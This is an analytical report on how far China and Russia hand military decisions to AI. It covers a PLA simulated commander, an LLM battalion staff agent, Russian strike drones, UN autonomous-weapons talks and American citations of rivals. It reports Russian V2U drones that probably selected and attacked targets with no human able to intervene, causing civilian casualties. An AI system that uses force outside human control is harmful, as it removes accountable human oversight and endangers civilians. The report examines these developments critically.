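Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post in 2024 (*Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*) that Chinese researchers had given a program supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. This is the highest command role they are known to have given to software, and it exists only in these games. The program's makers confine it to a laboratory at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang.

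*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) appears to be the paper behind the story, since its lead author and subject match. Chen gives the journal's name as Common Control & Simulation, probably a mistranslation of Command Control and Simulation. He says the work became public in May 2024, but a library catalogue dates the paper to February 2025, so the journal may have published it online before printing it.

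The PLA uses computer simulations to test its plans for joint operations, which combine several services. When a simulated battle departs from the plan, the overall commander has to react, but the existing simulations had no command entity able to do so, and there were too few human commanders to take part. Jia's team therefore built a simulated commander, with one model of how a commander thinks and another of how he behaves. The team started from a theory of natural decision-making, in which experienced people under pressure seldom compare every option. They recognize a situation as similar to an earlier one and adapt what worked then.

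According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, the program begins with the character of a calm, seasoned strategist who quickly produces plans by recalling similar cases. The researchers can change this character, for example to resemble Peng Dehuai, who took risks against American forces in the Korean War, or the more cautious Lin Biao. They also limited how much the program can know, and some of its knowledge is deleted when its memory is full. It plays without a human in the loop, identifying new threats and changing its plans to meet them.

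That cap on memory is evidence that the program is not a prototype general, since an army that wanted software to make better decisions than its commanders would have no reason to limit its memory. Jia's team wanted a believable imitation of a human commander, flaws included, so that a plan would perform about as well in the simulation as it would under real officers.

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, expects better simulations to help the PLA train troops who have never fought and to produce training data for an eventual "command brain". She writes that PLA researchers see AI in battlefield command and control as the next development, but a distant one.

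According to Chen, China forbids AI to lead the armed forces outside the laboratory. He links this ban to the principle that the Party commands the gun, under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA. That principle determines which people command the army, so a missile battery that fired on its own within limits the Commission had approved would not obviously violate it.

Chen also writes that forward units such as drones and robotic dogs are getting more freedom of movement and the power to fire, while people keep command at headquarters. If that describes current practice, it is standing authority, and it resembles the tactical delegation that three Academy of Military Science researchers proposed in 2019. EurAsian Times, retelling the same research, describes the extra freedom of movement as a future development and does not mention permission to fire. Only an order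 or a named unit could show which version is right, and a general sentence in a news story is weak evidence that China is letting machines fire on their own.

### The battalion agent

In March 2026, the journal that printed Jia's paper published another about a tool much closer to the battlefield. The paper's lead author, Huang Bo, works at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) gives the details, though its headline overstates what the article reports.

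Huang's agent combines large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with live battlefield data. Reports reach a battalion headquarters in fragments from many sources. The agent fits them together, filters out what doesn't matter, shows the commander the most serious dangers and points out what he still does not know. It does the work of a staff officer and the commander still gives the orders, so it is decision support, although the article calls it "autonomous".

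The team tried it in a simulated amphibious landing, with troops and armor pushing inland from a beachhead. The five military experts who took part had served an average of 12 years and had research experience in amphibious warfare. According to the article, the command team acted 43% faster with the agent than before. When jamming disrupted communications, the agent recalled vital data with more than 90% accuracy, which the human commanders could not match.

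The headline presents the first result as a machine beating human commanders by 43%, but the text describes people working faster with a tool than without it. The text also says that the team "pitted" the agent against the experts. If "43% faster" means 43% less time, a decision that took ten minutes would take under six. If it means 43% more decisions in the same time, that decision would take about seven. CW Pakistan does not say which is meant, how many times the team ran the landing, or whether the faster decisions were good. Five people in one scenario would be a small test in any case.

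The result under jamming calls for similar caution. Recall measures how well the agent remembers reports it has already received, but jamming also stops new ones from arriving. Software with an excellent memory may therefore hold enemy positions that were accurate twenty minutes ago but are now out of date. A human commander who knows that his memory is patchy might hesitate to act on it.

On the evidence CW Pakistan gives, the agent is a prototype that has performed well in one simulation. CW Pakistan writes in its headline that China "deploys" the agent, and in its first sentence that the PLA has "reportedly deployed" it. Its evidence is that the researchers built the agent into a command information platform capable of supporting battalion operations, which a laboratory can do without any battalion using the platform. The researchers suggest that the agent may be the world's first autonomous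 command tool integrated into frontline operations, but CW Pakistan names no unit that has it, no field exercise and no order governing its use.

Huang's modest tool may matter more for AI safety than the virtual commander because it is meant for real battles. It is also built on language models, whose behavior is harder to specify and test than that of software that matches images to a template. An officer who sees only the dangers the agent selects has handed over part of his judgment, and he might never learn of anything it left out.

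### Purges and the idea of replacing commanders

The Foreign Affairs essay's case for replacing weak officers with AI rests on the leadership's distrust of the chain of command and its worry that those officers would be overmatched in a fast-moving war. Nouwens similarly suggests that continuing corruption among senior officers could lead the leadership to seek AI command systems as a way around disloyalty.

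Events since the requests were written have strengthened the argument. On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to the Commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin, whose career was in discipline inspection, still serves with him. The joint staff chief runs operational planning, and the post is empty for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of key leadership posts lower down have a permanent holder and nearly half have an interim one.

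The PLA requested planning software in 2023 and 2024, before China's leader removed his planners, so the requests were not a response to the vacancies. At most, they reflect the distrust that later led to the removals. A leader who has removed his planners could still turn to such software.

The empty posts also have possible explanations that don't involve software. Xi could refill the Commission at a single meeting of the Central Committee. Lim suggests that he may leave posts empty because he accepts the damage to readiness in exchange for loyalty, or because he regards the Commission as ceremonial now that authority runs through him and his personal staff. If authority does run that way, his staff have already filled the gap. Lim also reports Wuthnow's view that the disruption is temporary, and that better-credentialed commanders will arrive in the late 2020s with less standing to resist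 Xi's optimism about war. The case for replacing commanders with software would then weaken, although the new commanders might be no more willing to question the software's recommendations.

Lim's main objection is that the machines would learn from frightened people. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a reason to overstate his unit's readiness. Software that relies on reports like his would repeat the exaggeration and make it look precise. The leadership knows about the problem, since the Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in disciplinary regulations it issued at the end of 2025. Lim limits the objection to systems that depend on human reporting. The Foreign Affairs essay describes some weaknesses of other systems.

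| Purpose of the system | Main input | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the PLA's own readiness and supplies | Reports from units | Officers who exaggerate out of fear |
| Following foreign politics and crises | News and social media | Rivals who flood the internet with false signals |
| Finding ships, submarines and vehicles | Cameras, radar and sonar | Deception, and too few military images to train on |

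False reports would also mislead a human chief of staff, but an experienced general may know which units always claim to be ready, or may telephone someone he served with twenty years ago to check. A model trained on the same reports would learn to treat the exaggeration as normal. Removing the generals and adopting the software would therefore each make the other more dangerous.

The objection is a strong argument that substitution would work badly, but a weaker one that Xi won't try it. To be deterred, he would have to realize that the data are bad, and the officers best placed to tell him have the most to lose. He might also decide to watch his officers more closely and then trust the data. The PLA has requested tools to scan phones for hidden apps, gambling and use of software that bypasses China's internet controls, although Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets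 were PLA personnel or civilians.

All this pressure comes from inside China. Xi distrusts his officers because of their loyalties, corruption and inexperience, and he could distrust them just as much if the Pentagon had no AI. American strength adds to the pressure by making that inexperience more dangerous, but American delegation of decisions to AI has no effect on it. A firm American rule that a person must approve every strike would not ease Xi's fear of his own generals.

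If Xi did give software more authority because of a domestic quarrel, the first step would have no American cause, which is awkward for the ratchet argument. American officials who noticed the change would probably see it as a move in a race with them, and might loosen their own rules in reply. For that to prompt a further change in Beijing, China's leaders would have to care about the American rules for reasons other than the ones that first moved them.

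The purchases do look more like a contest with the United States. Like the Pentagon, the PLA wants large numbers of cheap drones and networks linking sensors and weapons across the services. The Foreign Affairs essay predicts that such parallel experiments will lock both countries into a rapid cycle of technological change. That is a race to build technology rather than to delegate command to AI, though fast weapons will make human approval look slower.

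### How far practice lags behind the texts

Chinese officers were predicting machine-led warfare in print by 2018. The best public evidence since then of AI in Chinese command is a laboratory program, a staff tool tried in a simulated landing, and thousands of requests for prototypes. Public evidence will always trail what the PLA has, and Nouwens thinks outsiders cannot reliably measure how far it has integrated AI. Parades do not help much. Drones and robot dogs have appeared in public, but experts told Euronews (*AI is the key to global power status*, 2026) that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear. Still, the gap between forecast and practice is so wide that secrecy is unlikely to explain all of it.

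Weaknesses in the PLA itself would explain some of the rest. In *Peace Disease*, a November 2026 report for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman deliberately looked for such weaknesses to balance a literature that they think dwells on Chinese strengths. They relied partly on interviews with military operators from six places, including Taiwan, Japan and India, who had dealt with Chinese forces directly. They find improvement almost across the board, but conclude that the PLA could struggle in wartime with joint operations and with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and striking unplanned targets.

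The coastal battery in the third arrangement would have to do dynamic targeting all night. If the PLA's people and sensors are slow at it, commanders have a motive to automate it, and the many requests for finding and tracking targets fit that motive. The requests for undersea sensing match another weakness on the CSIS list, the PLA's trouble detecting submarines. On this reading, the procurement documents partly list what the PLA cannot yet do well, so an American who quotes them as a list of Chinese capabilities is misreading them.

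Some of the PLA's delays have little to do with technology. A Chinese unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues see a risk of disagreement and confusion between them in combat. Huang's agent could cut the time a battalion takes to understand a situation by 43%, but the two officers could still disagree about what to do. Party leaders regard the dual structure as a strength because it reinforces their control. For software to act faster than the two officers can agree, party leaders would have to accept less control or set the software's limits in advance.

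The CSIS report also lists falsified training certificates and evaluations among the ways corruption may compromise the PLA's ability to fight. That supports Lim's worry about data, and it means that even the Central Military Commission might not know how an AI tool had performed in the field. An officer whose career depends on a successful exercise has a strong incentive to report that the new system worked. A Chinese announcement that software had commanded a battalion in training would therefore need more checking than the same announcement from a force whose records outsiders could trust.

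Chinese specialists also have doubts. For a 2024 study, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed barriers to building or fielding it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. They worried about how the PLA collects and manages data, about its high-end sensors, and about weak technical standards and testing. Many thought that untrustworthy AI could hit friendly troops or civilians, or start or widen a war. Some of these concerns may be out of date, since some of the writers would not have known about secret programs and the articles predate the current generation of language models. The shortage of military data probably persists, since the Foreign Affairs essay still described it in 2026.

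Some of these doubts favor giving machines more authority. The Chinese specialists Bresnick studied also feared that the PLA could not keep its communications working in an intense war, which gives it a reason to let drones finish an attack alone. The CSIS paper recommends that the United States attack the PLA's networks aggressively in wartime to create uncertainty among its commanders. Chinese planners who expect such attacks have a reason to grant machines standing authority. In that case the pressure comes from American jamming and cyberattacks, not from the United States delegating decisions to machines. The planners would, however, be granting authority to systems that Chinese specialists say the PLA does not yet test well enough.

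## Russian statements on autonomy set against Russian practice

The PLA has mostly tested its command software in simulations. Russia tests drones and command software in combat, and Ukrainian engineers take apart recovered drones, so outsiders can check much of what Russians say about autonomy against the equipment. The statements below come from Vladimir Putin talking to arms makers and investors, officers writing for other officers, and diplomats arguing over treaty wording. Some speakers claim capabilities and others announce intentions, but none of them says here that a machine has permission to decide.

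### Putin's speeches

Putin's best-known remark on AI dates from 2017, when he told students that whoever led in the field would become "ruler of the world". The prediction concerned national power, not Russian weapons. He revised it in November 2026 at AI Journey, the annual conference of the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) reports him saying that the situation has "changed dramatically" and that owning the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. He said a leading country must also reorganize its government and economy so that people and autonomous systems work well together.

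Putin was more specific on April 23, 2025, when he spoke to the officials who oversee Russia's arms industry. According to the Kremlin transcript, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025), he asked for more domestic software and AI in automated battle command systems, because the first to use AI in war would have "huge advantages on the battlefield". He did not say whether the software should advise commanders or decide for them. He also said that Russian factories had delivered over 1.5 million drones the previous year, including about 4,000 a day that were FPV drones, which pilots steer using live video from the drone's camera.

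In June 2025, Putin ordered that the next ten-year armament program center on advanced technology, particularly AI, according to Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026). The program is secret, so the order shows his priority but doesn't identify particular weapons.

In April 2026 Putin said that Russia needed its own AI for defense and security, and that AI agents were approaching a new level of independence, as the Serbian newspaper Alo's *PUTIN NAJAVIO DRASTIČNU PROMENU ZEMLJE!* ("Putin announces a drastic change in the country!") reported. The Romanian newspaper Libertatea's *Vladimir Putin vrea de urgență un AI suveran rus* ("Vladimir Putin urgently wants a sovereign Russian AI") attributed this urgency to American success with AI against Iran. The newspaper made that connection by setting his words beside the American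 use of Maven, a system that combines sensor data and recommends targets. In June Putin himself drew a comparison when he answered a question about drones and AI at the St Petersburg economic forum, saying that the United States and Europe were actively developing the field "and we are doing it too", according to 5-tv.ru's *Путин* (2026) ("Putin"). Like his 2020 call to match American and NATO advantages, this is evidence of a race to develop AI, not to give it authority.

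### What officers write

The Defence Ministry set out its policy on military AI in a 2022 concept, but most of the public detail on how officers expect to use AI comes from military journals. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Bondar's February 2026 report for CSIS, surveys these journals, including *Military Thought*, the ministry's journal of military theory. Officers writing in them have long wanted a single automated system that connects sensors, headquarters and weapons. AI would be the system's "intelligent component", forecasting how far and how fast an attack would advance and what losses it would bring, then mapping out options for both sides. The commander would choose among the options and remain responsible for the choice.

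These writers therefore say they intend to build decision support, and they explicitly reserve authority for people. But they are writing about planning in headquarters, so their formula, like the Chinese one, does not rule out a drone that chooses which truck to attack.

Russian specialists are modest about capability. Engineers grade technology on a readiness scale from 1, when someone has only observed the basic principle, to 9, when a system has proved itself in use. The specialists put their software for interpreting images, radar and sonar at 6 to 9, and their software for analyzing text at 1 to 3. Yet paperwork takes over 55% of the time commanders spend planning and running operations, so the software that would relieve them is far less ready than the software that recognizes vehicles from the air. An army in this position will probably automate the final stage of an attack long before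 it automates the planning.

By early 2025, Russian military scholars were also admitting in print that the armed forces had no complete system for managing drones and were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. The gap they described fits what Russian units were using at the front, though officers may exaggerate such gaps to win funding.

Engineers and futurists have gone further than the officers. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology at CNA, told Fox News that Russian developers envision a slow evolution toward a point where "humans are going to be involved as little as possible". He added that some of these statements predate the 2022 invasion, in which Russia has relied heavily on manpower. Developers may intend to build such weapons, but they cannot authorize the army to use them. Bendett writes in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* that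 it is often hard to tell whether the ministry has used AI-enabled weapons at all.

Foreign analysts have also speculated about AI at the highest level of Russian command. Defense One (2021) described a research paper suggesting that Russia could use AI as a decision aid at its National Defense Management Center, which would run the military side of a crisis, and might try to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. Russian officials had not announced such plans.

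### The argument in Geneva

Russia's most consequential public position on autonomous weapons is that existing humanitarian law already covers them. Its diplomats have argued this for years at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. CCW members decide by consensus, so each has a veto. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on new rules. Russia voted against, along with the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, and China abstained.

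The CCW's members met in Geneva the next month to decide whether to start those negotiations. On the opening day, November 16, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part, which left the meeting without an agenda. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that campaigners saw the objection as a way to avoid criticism of Russia's alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

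The conference ran into the morning of November 21. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* ("Russia blocked an agreement on limiting autonomous weapons at UN talks", 2026) that they have until 2028 to work on it.

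The vote and the veto are good evidence that Russia wants to be free to authorize autonomous weapons, but only weak evidence that it has done so. The United States also opposed binding rules, even though its own published directive requires senior review of most such weapons. Russia's conduct in Geneva matters more for the last step of the ratchet, because a treaty is one of the few ways rivals could step back together.

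Five days after the conference ended, Putin told the audience at AI Journey that Russia should define which actions AI agents may not take without human supervision. He probably did not mean weapons, since he proposed this together with insurance against agents' mistakes, and the AI law that his government drafted in March 2026 exempts defense and security. Applied to weapons, it would be a stricter rule about authority than his diplomats would discuss. In the same speech he said that AI agents could make the technology a more powerful instrument for causing harm in the military sphere, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He also said that building AI into operations and production could be irreversible for companies, and the same might be true for an army reorganized around autonomous drones.

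### Command software in use

Russia still does not have the full automated command system. It used one component, a control system for front-line units, in its Kavkaz 2016 exercise and had it in production by 2018. In the field, the component's data links proved unreliable, units could not integrate it consistently, and it was vulnerable to electronic attack. In August 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a successor called Svod, due for field trials that autumn. CSIS could not establish whether Svod was a new design or a reworked version of the old one.

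Soldiers meanwhile relied on a hiking app, a chat service for video gamers and software from volunteers. The most successful volunteer product is Glaz/Groza, which was fairly widespread by August 2025. A strike with it runs as follows:

1. A drone pilot sees a target and marks it on the screen with one click.
2. Glaz, the program on the drone's controller, works out the coordinates and sends them to a second soldier's tablet.
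3. Groza, the program on the tablet, calculates the range, direction and elevation for the gun.
4. An officer sends these to the gun crew.
5. The pilot marks where the shell landed, and Groza calculates a correction.

Russia has cut the time from finding a target to hitting it from hours to a few minutes. People still choose the targets and order the shots, so the gain in speed came from decision support alone. That weakens the argument, common among Chinese writers, that the pace of war forces armies to take people out of the decision.

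The Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch Russia established in 2025, also depend mainly on people. Their leading unit, Rubicon, began in August 2024 as an elite drone unit and school, and its pilots travel along the front teaching others. An academy may open in 2027. The branch's deputy head, Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, has said that drones carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions. People fly most of those drones, though an American reader could take the figure to mean that machines do most of Russia's shooting.

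The Defence Ministry is collecting the data it would need to change that. In 2025 Belousov ordered a database of drone strikes that links each pilot's videos to a personal identification number and provides training data for AI. The PLA has no comparable source of combat footage. Filmed strikes are also harder to falsify than the written readiness reports that Chinese software might rely on, although pilots could still leave out their misses.

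Russia's institutions will probably slow the spread of AI from the front to higher levels of command. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* finds that the army absorbs new equipment easily but stalls when it has to reorganize, as it did with targeting data from China. The army can adopt a drone with a new chip as equipment, but it would have to reorganize to let software share authority with a headquarters staff.

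### Kronshtadt's swarm

Kronshtadt, a private Russian maker of large long-range drones, claimed far more autonomy than it delivered. At the 2021 Dubai Airshow it presented a new workstation for operators of its Orion drone as part of a gradual move toward autonomy. That year it also showed plans for the Grom, an unmanned combat aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones, which would share data, reassign tasks in flight and replace a lost leader. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it would develop swarm software with another drone maker, which Bondar takes as a sign that its own efforts had failed. At a Russian arms fair in 2024 it showed only a revised Grom airframe.

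CSIS found no public evidence that the swarm ever entered service, and the Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed had not seen one. This absence is stronger evidence than it would be for most secret programs, because Russia readily sends half-finished weapons into combat, where a working swarm would probably have been seen. Specialists who examined downed Orions found many commercial American parts but none of the advanced onboard computers that such autonomy normally requires. Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated help. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

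Kronshtadt exaggerated its swarm's capability, and even its own brochures described an operator choosing the targets. The swarm was therefore not evidence that Russia was letting machines decide.

### Who picks the target

Bondar's report also covers three strike drones that Russia has used in combat. People have a different role in each, and the V2U changed during 2025.

| Drone | Who chooses the target | What the software does |
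|---|---|---|
| Lancet | People on the ground, using video from a reconnaissance drone | Refines the final approach if the operator switches it on |
| Molniya | The operator, who locks on to it | Follows the locked object and completes the attack if the link drops |
| V2U recovered in June and July 2025 | The software, or an operator connected by a mobile phone network | Searches for and recognizes targets |
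| V2U recovered in October and November 2025 | The software, or whoever planned the flight | Everything after launch |

ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, says it has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video doubted that the software had flown the last part of that attack, because the Lancet's movements looked like a human pilot's.

The Molniya is simpler than the Lancet and far more common. Its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying what it is. Basic versions started at about $300, against some $50,000 for a Lancet, and in September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets. In both designs a person chooses the target before the software takes over, so they would count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Most of the AI that Russia is known to use in strikes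 is of this kind.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U strike drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Its computer is built around an Nvidia module. There was reason to doubt the claim, because early V2Us also carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that let operators fly them manually (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*). The same month, the Institute for the Study of War concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with one.

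The drones recovered that autumn had no modem or other outside link. After launch nobody could have steered them, approved a target or called them off, so the institute's description no longer fits. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The drones reportedly run YOLOv5, a widely available program that detects vehicles and people in video.

The missing modem proves only that no person took part after launch, so "likely" is the right word. A planner could have chosen a building beforehand and loaded photographs of the route for the software to navigate by. The recognition software makes it more probable that the drone searched for targets, but the crew's instructions are not public, as with the drone that hit the Zaporizhzhia gas station.

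Bondar's most striking example is weaker evidence than the hardware. She reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She treats this as evidence that the drones selected their own targets and decided as a group. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so operators may have redirected the seven drones. Observers on the ground can also see a drone's actual route more easily than they can learn its planned one.

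Some claims about other Russian drones go beyond the evidence. Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia computer in a downed Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed. Experts cited in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* only "believed" that it allowed target recognition, but a Ukrainian officer said that a similar model identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. A computer that can run target-recognition software may be running something else. Ukraine also has a reason to favor the more alarming interpretation, since it wants tighter controls on exports of these chips.

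Even with these doubts, the V2U probably went beyond anything Russian officials had publicly endorsed. *Military Thought* was describing AI that advises commanders while crews were launching drones that commanders could not contact. Bondar adds that Russia kept deploying the V2U despite the civilian casualties it caused. An army that tolerates such errors has less need to wait for reliable software or for doctrine that permits autonomous attacks.

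### A war as the source of pressure

Jamming and a shortage of soldiers both give Russia reason to use drones that can finish an attack alone. Some Russian contract soldiers reach the front after three weeks of training, and a drone that guides itself takes less skill to operate. Putin has described AI as a remedy for labor shortages in the economy. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026) argues more generally that scarcity has led America's adversaries to make choices that produce more lethal weapons than Western purchasing does.

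If the Pentagon tightened Directive 3000.09, Russian drone makers would still have no reason to put the modem back. Ukraine affects Russian engineers more directly than any other rival. Russian scholars compare their drone management with Ukraine's Delta system, and Ukrainian sources have described a Russian program, Astra-M, that closely resembles it. One side's software has prompted the other's, which is the kind of reaction the ratchet depends on, but Delta gives soldiers a shared picture of the battlefield and does not authorize machines to fire.

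Russia could still put pressure on other militaries. An American or Chinese planner who wants to loosen a rule can now point to a recovered weapon, the V2U, instead of a newspaper article predicting one. But the V2U supports only a narrow case. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms, and the battery version flies 40 to 60 kilometers. It shows that an army under strain may let software choose a vehicle to hit, but Russian officers have not proposed giving software command of anything larger.

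## How American planners cite China and Russia

An American planner who wants faster automation can point to the V2U, the Russian drone that probably chose its own targets. Official American statements about rivals and AI are usually much less specific. Officials say China and Russia have AI capabilities, or predict that the two countries will delegate decisions to machines. No official in the documents discussed here claimed that either country had already given a machine authority to use force.

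Much of what Americans know about Chinese thinking comes from translated and summarized texts. Each person who handles a text can drop a qualification without meaning to mislead.

### From a Chinese textbook to an Army handbook

Outsiders can trace most of the route by which the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the textbook for senior PLA officers, reached Washington from Beijing. Wuthnow noted in China Brief that Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, a deputy commandant of China's National Defense University, led the drafting team. Wuthnow regards the book as teaching material, not doctrine.

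In January 2022 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the U.S. Air Force's research institute on China, published an English translation of the book. In the release notice, *In Their Own Words*, the editors called it "a capstone document on PRC's current military strategy", which ranks it higher than Wuthnow did. They added that they had translated it with software and expected "inconsistencies and errors". The common Chinese auxiliary verb *yao* can mean "will", "should" or "must", so one wrong word can turn a forecast into a recommendation or an instruction.

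Translators also decide how much to tell readers about an author. When the Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute (CMSI, 2024) translated work by Wang Chengfei, it explained that he directs a research office at the PLA's Naval Research Academy and has drawn up technical requirements for the navy's unmanned equipment. American readers can then allow for his professional interest in that equipment.

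*How China Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, a 2025 handbook from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, uses the Air Force translation of the textbook. It cites the book for a passage, unrelated to AI, on "People's War", Mao's idea of mobilizing a whole society to fight. The endnote misspells General Xiao's surname as "Shao" and lists him as editor, without his rank or post.

The analysts defined intelligentized warfare twice and gave no source either time. In one definition, AI and other technologies "support rapid decisionmaking", and in the other they improve decisions and "enhance human-machine collaboration". NIDS (2022), a publication of the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, paraphrases the Chinese idea more fully: AI "takes command and makes decisions in a mutually complementary manner with human officers". Without the words about human officers, this would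 describe delegating command to AI. The Army's summary instead leaves out command, so its readers would not learn that Chinese writers discuss a command role for AI at all.

The handbook's main qualification comes in an appendix after the conclusion, where the analysts acknowledge that China does not publish its doctrine and tactics. They relied instead on publications from two PLA institutions, and have "moderate confidence" that these are still important. The main text, however, describes without qualification what "PLA joint defense doctrine requires". The handbook also builds on *Chinese Tactics*, an Army manual from August 2021. According to FAS's *How would China fight a war against the US?*, the manual presents PLA theory "largely as written" and generally leaves out what PLA units do in practice. An American officer could study both publications without learning how well the PLA performs.

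The Army analysts also cited the Pentagon's annual reports on China for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and took from the 2022 report the claim that the PLA had adopted "Multidomain Precision Warfare" as its core concept. A planner who finds that claim in both the Army publication and the Pentagon report may mistake it for the finding of two independent sources.

The analysts do include some information about human command. They explain that a Chinese nuclear strike needs authorization from a "Supreme Command", which they understand to mean Xi and the highest Party leaders, and they stress how far the PLA centralizes command. But news stories are shorter and can include less of this detail. Jim Morris of the defense website Warrior Maven opened his article on the handbook with its warning about China's "potent combination of economic strength, technological prowess" and grand strategic vision.

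In the handbook's foreword, Ian Sullivan, the command's senior intelligence official, says he expects it to inform courses at Army schools, Army doctrine and the mock enemy that units fight at training centers. The mock enemy could affect attitudes to delegating decisions to AI. If it fights as Chinese textbooks recommend, American officers may practice against an opponent that is faster and better coordinated than the real PLA, and some may conclude that a person cannot approve shots quickly enough.

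The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 cites no Chinese text, translation or Army handbook. Its public version names neither China nor Russia, though a classified annex may. Outsiders can see how a Chinese text loses its caveats before it reaches an Army training handbook, but they therefore cannot show that the text influenced the strategy.

### What officials and their advisers claimed, 2014 to 2025

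In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for what became known as the Third Offset, a way to make up for rivals' strengths with better technology. Nuclear weapons had served that purpose in the 1950s, and stealth and precision weapons from the 1970s. Hagel was responding to rivals that had modernized their forces while the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. His deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomy at the center of the plan.

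In speeches in late 2015, Work argued that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link in a system and would therefore drift toward full automation. As evidence, he cited the Soviet Union, which he said had intended to fully automate its network of sensors and long-range weapons. He also cited General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, who had said that a fully robotic unit able to operate independently might soon be possible.

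In March 2016, Robert Work told a Washington Post audience that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how best to compete. He also said the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, and would delegate authority only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare.

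This is the clearest official statement of the fourth link in the ratchet, in which one side loosens its rules because of the other's. But Work stated it as a possibility, and he had little evidence of the rival's behavior. The Soviet example shows what one authoritarian state planned decades earlier. Gerasimov was describing what robots might be able to do, and he did not indicate what they would be permitted to do.

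Chinese texts became more prominent in the argument after China published its 2019 defense white paper. The government wrote in it that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon and implied that the PLA had not finished mechanizing.

In *The Chinese Way of War* (2020), a study for the Army command that plans future forces, Timothy Thomas of the nonprofit research company MITRE called this account "a total fabrication" of China's real abilities. He saw it as an example of the old stratagem "appear weak when strong". Chinese governments practice deception, so he may have been right about some programs. But an analyst who believes Chinese claims of strength and dismisses admissions of weakness as deception will conclude that China is strong whatever its government publishes. Chinese specialists have also described many of the same weaknesses in journals written for each other, where they have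 less reason to deceive Americans.

Thomas also wrote that AI "is now being used to help design warfare". PLA authors do write about designing future wars, and some want AI to help, but Thomas reported this as already happening. His study included a survey of more than 400 article titles from the journal *China Military Science*. That is a reasonable way to see which subjects interest officers, but it reveals little about what their units do.

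Three months later the Pentagon published the 2020 edition of the report on the Chinese military that Congress requires every year. The American Security Council Foundation reprinted a story about it from the trade publication C4ISRNET, headlined "China moves toward new 'intelligentized' approach to warfare, says Pentagon". According to the story's first sentence, China was moving away from informatized warfare. Only a year earlier, the Chinese government had written that war was still moving toward informatized warfare, which remains the basis of China's military strategy.

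C4ISRNET left the Pentagon analysts' qualifications for its last paragraph. The PLA would need large amounts of good data on foreign armed forces and would probably struggle to recruit and keep people able to run intelligentized systems. Delegating command to lower levels might also conflict with its centralized structure. That last point complicates Work's argument. He expected authoritarian distrust of subordinates to lead to automation, while the analysts saw it as an obstacle to delegating decisions. Both could be right, since a government that distrusts its junior officers might still trust software that headquarters controls.

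The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress, published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Work was vice chair. The commissioners argued that human operators could not defend against AI-enabled missile, drone and cyber attacks without AI of their own. They asked for much more spending on AI and for a military ready to use it by 2025. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because they expected Russia and China to break any promise to comply.

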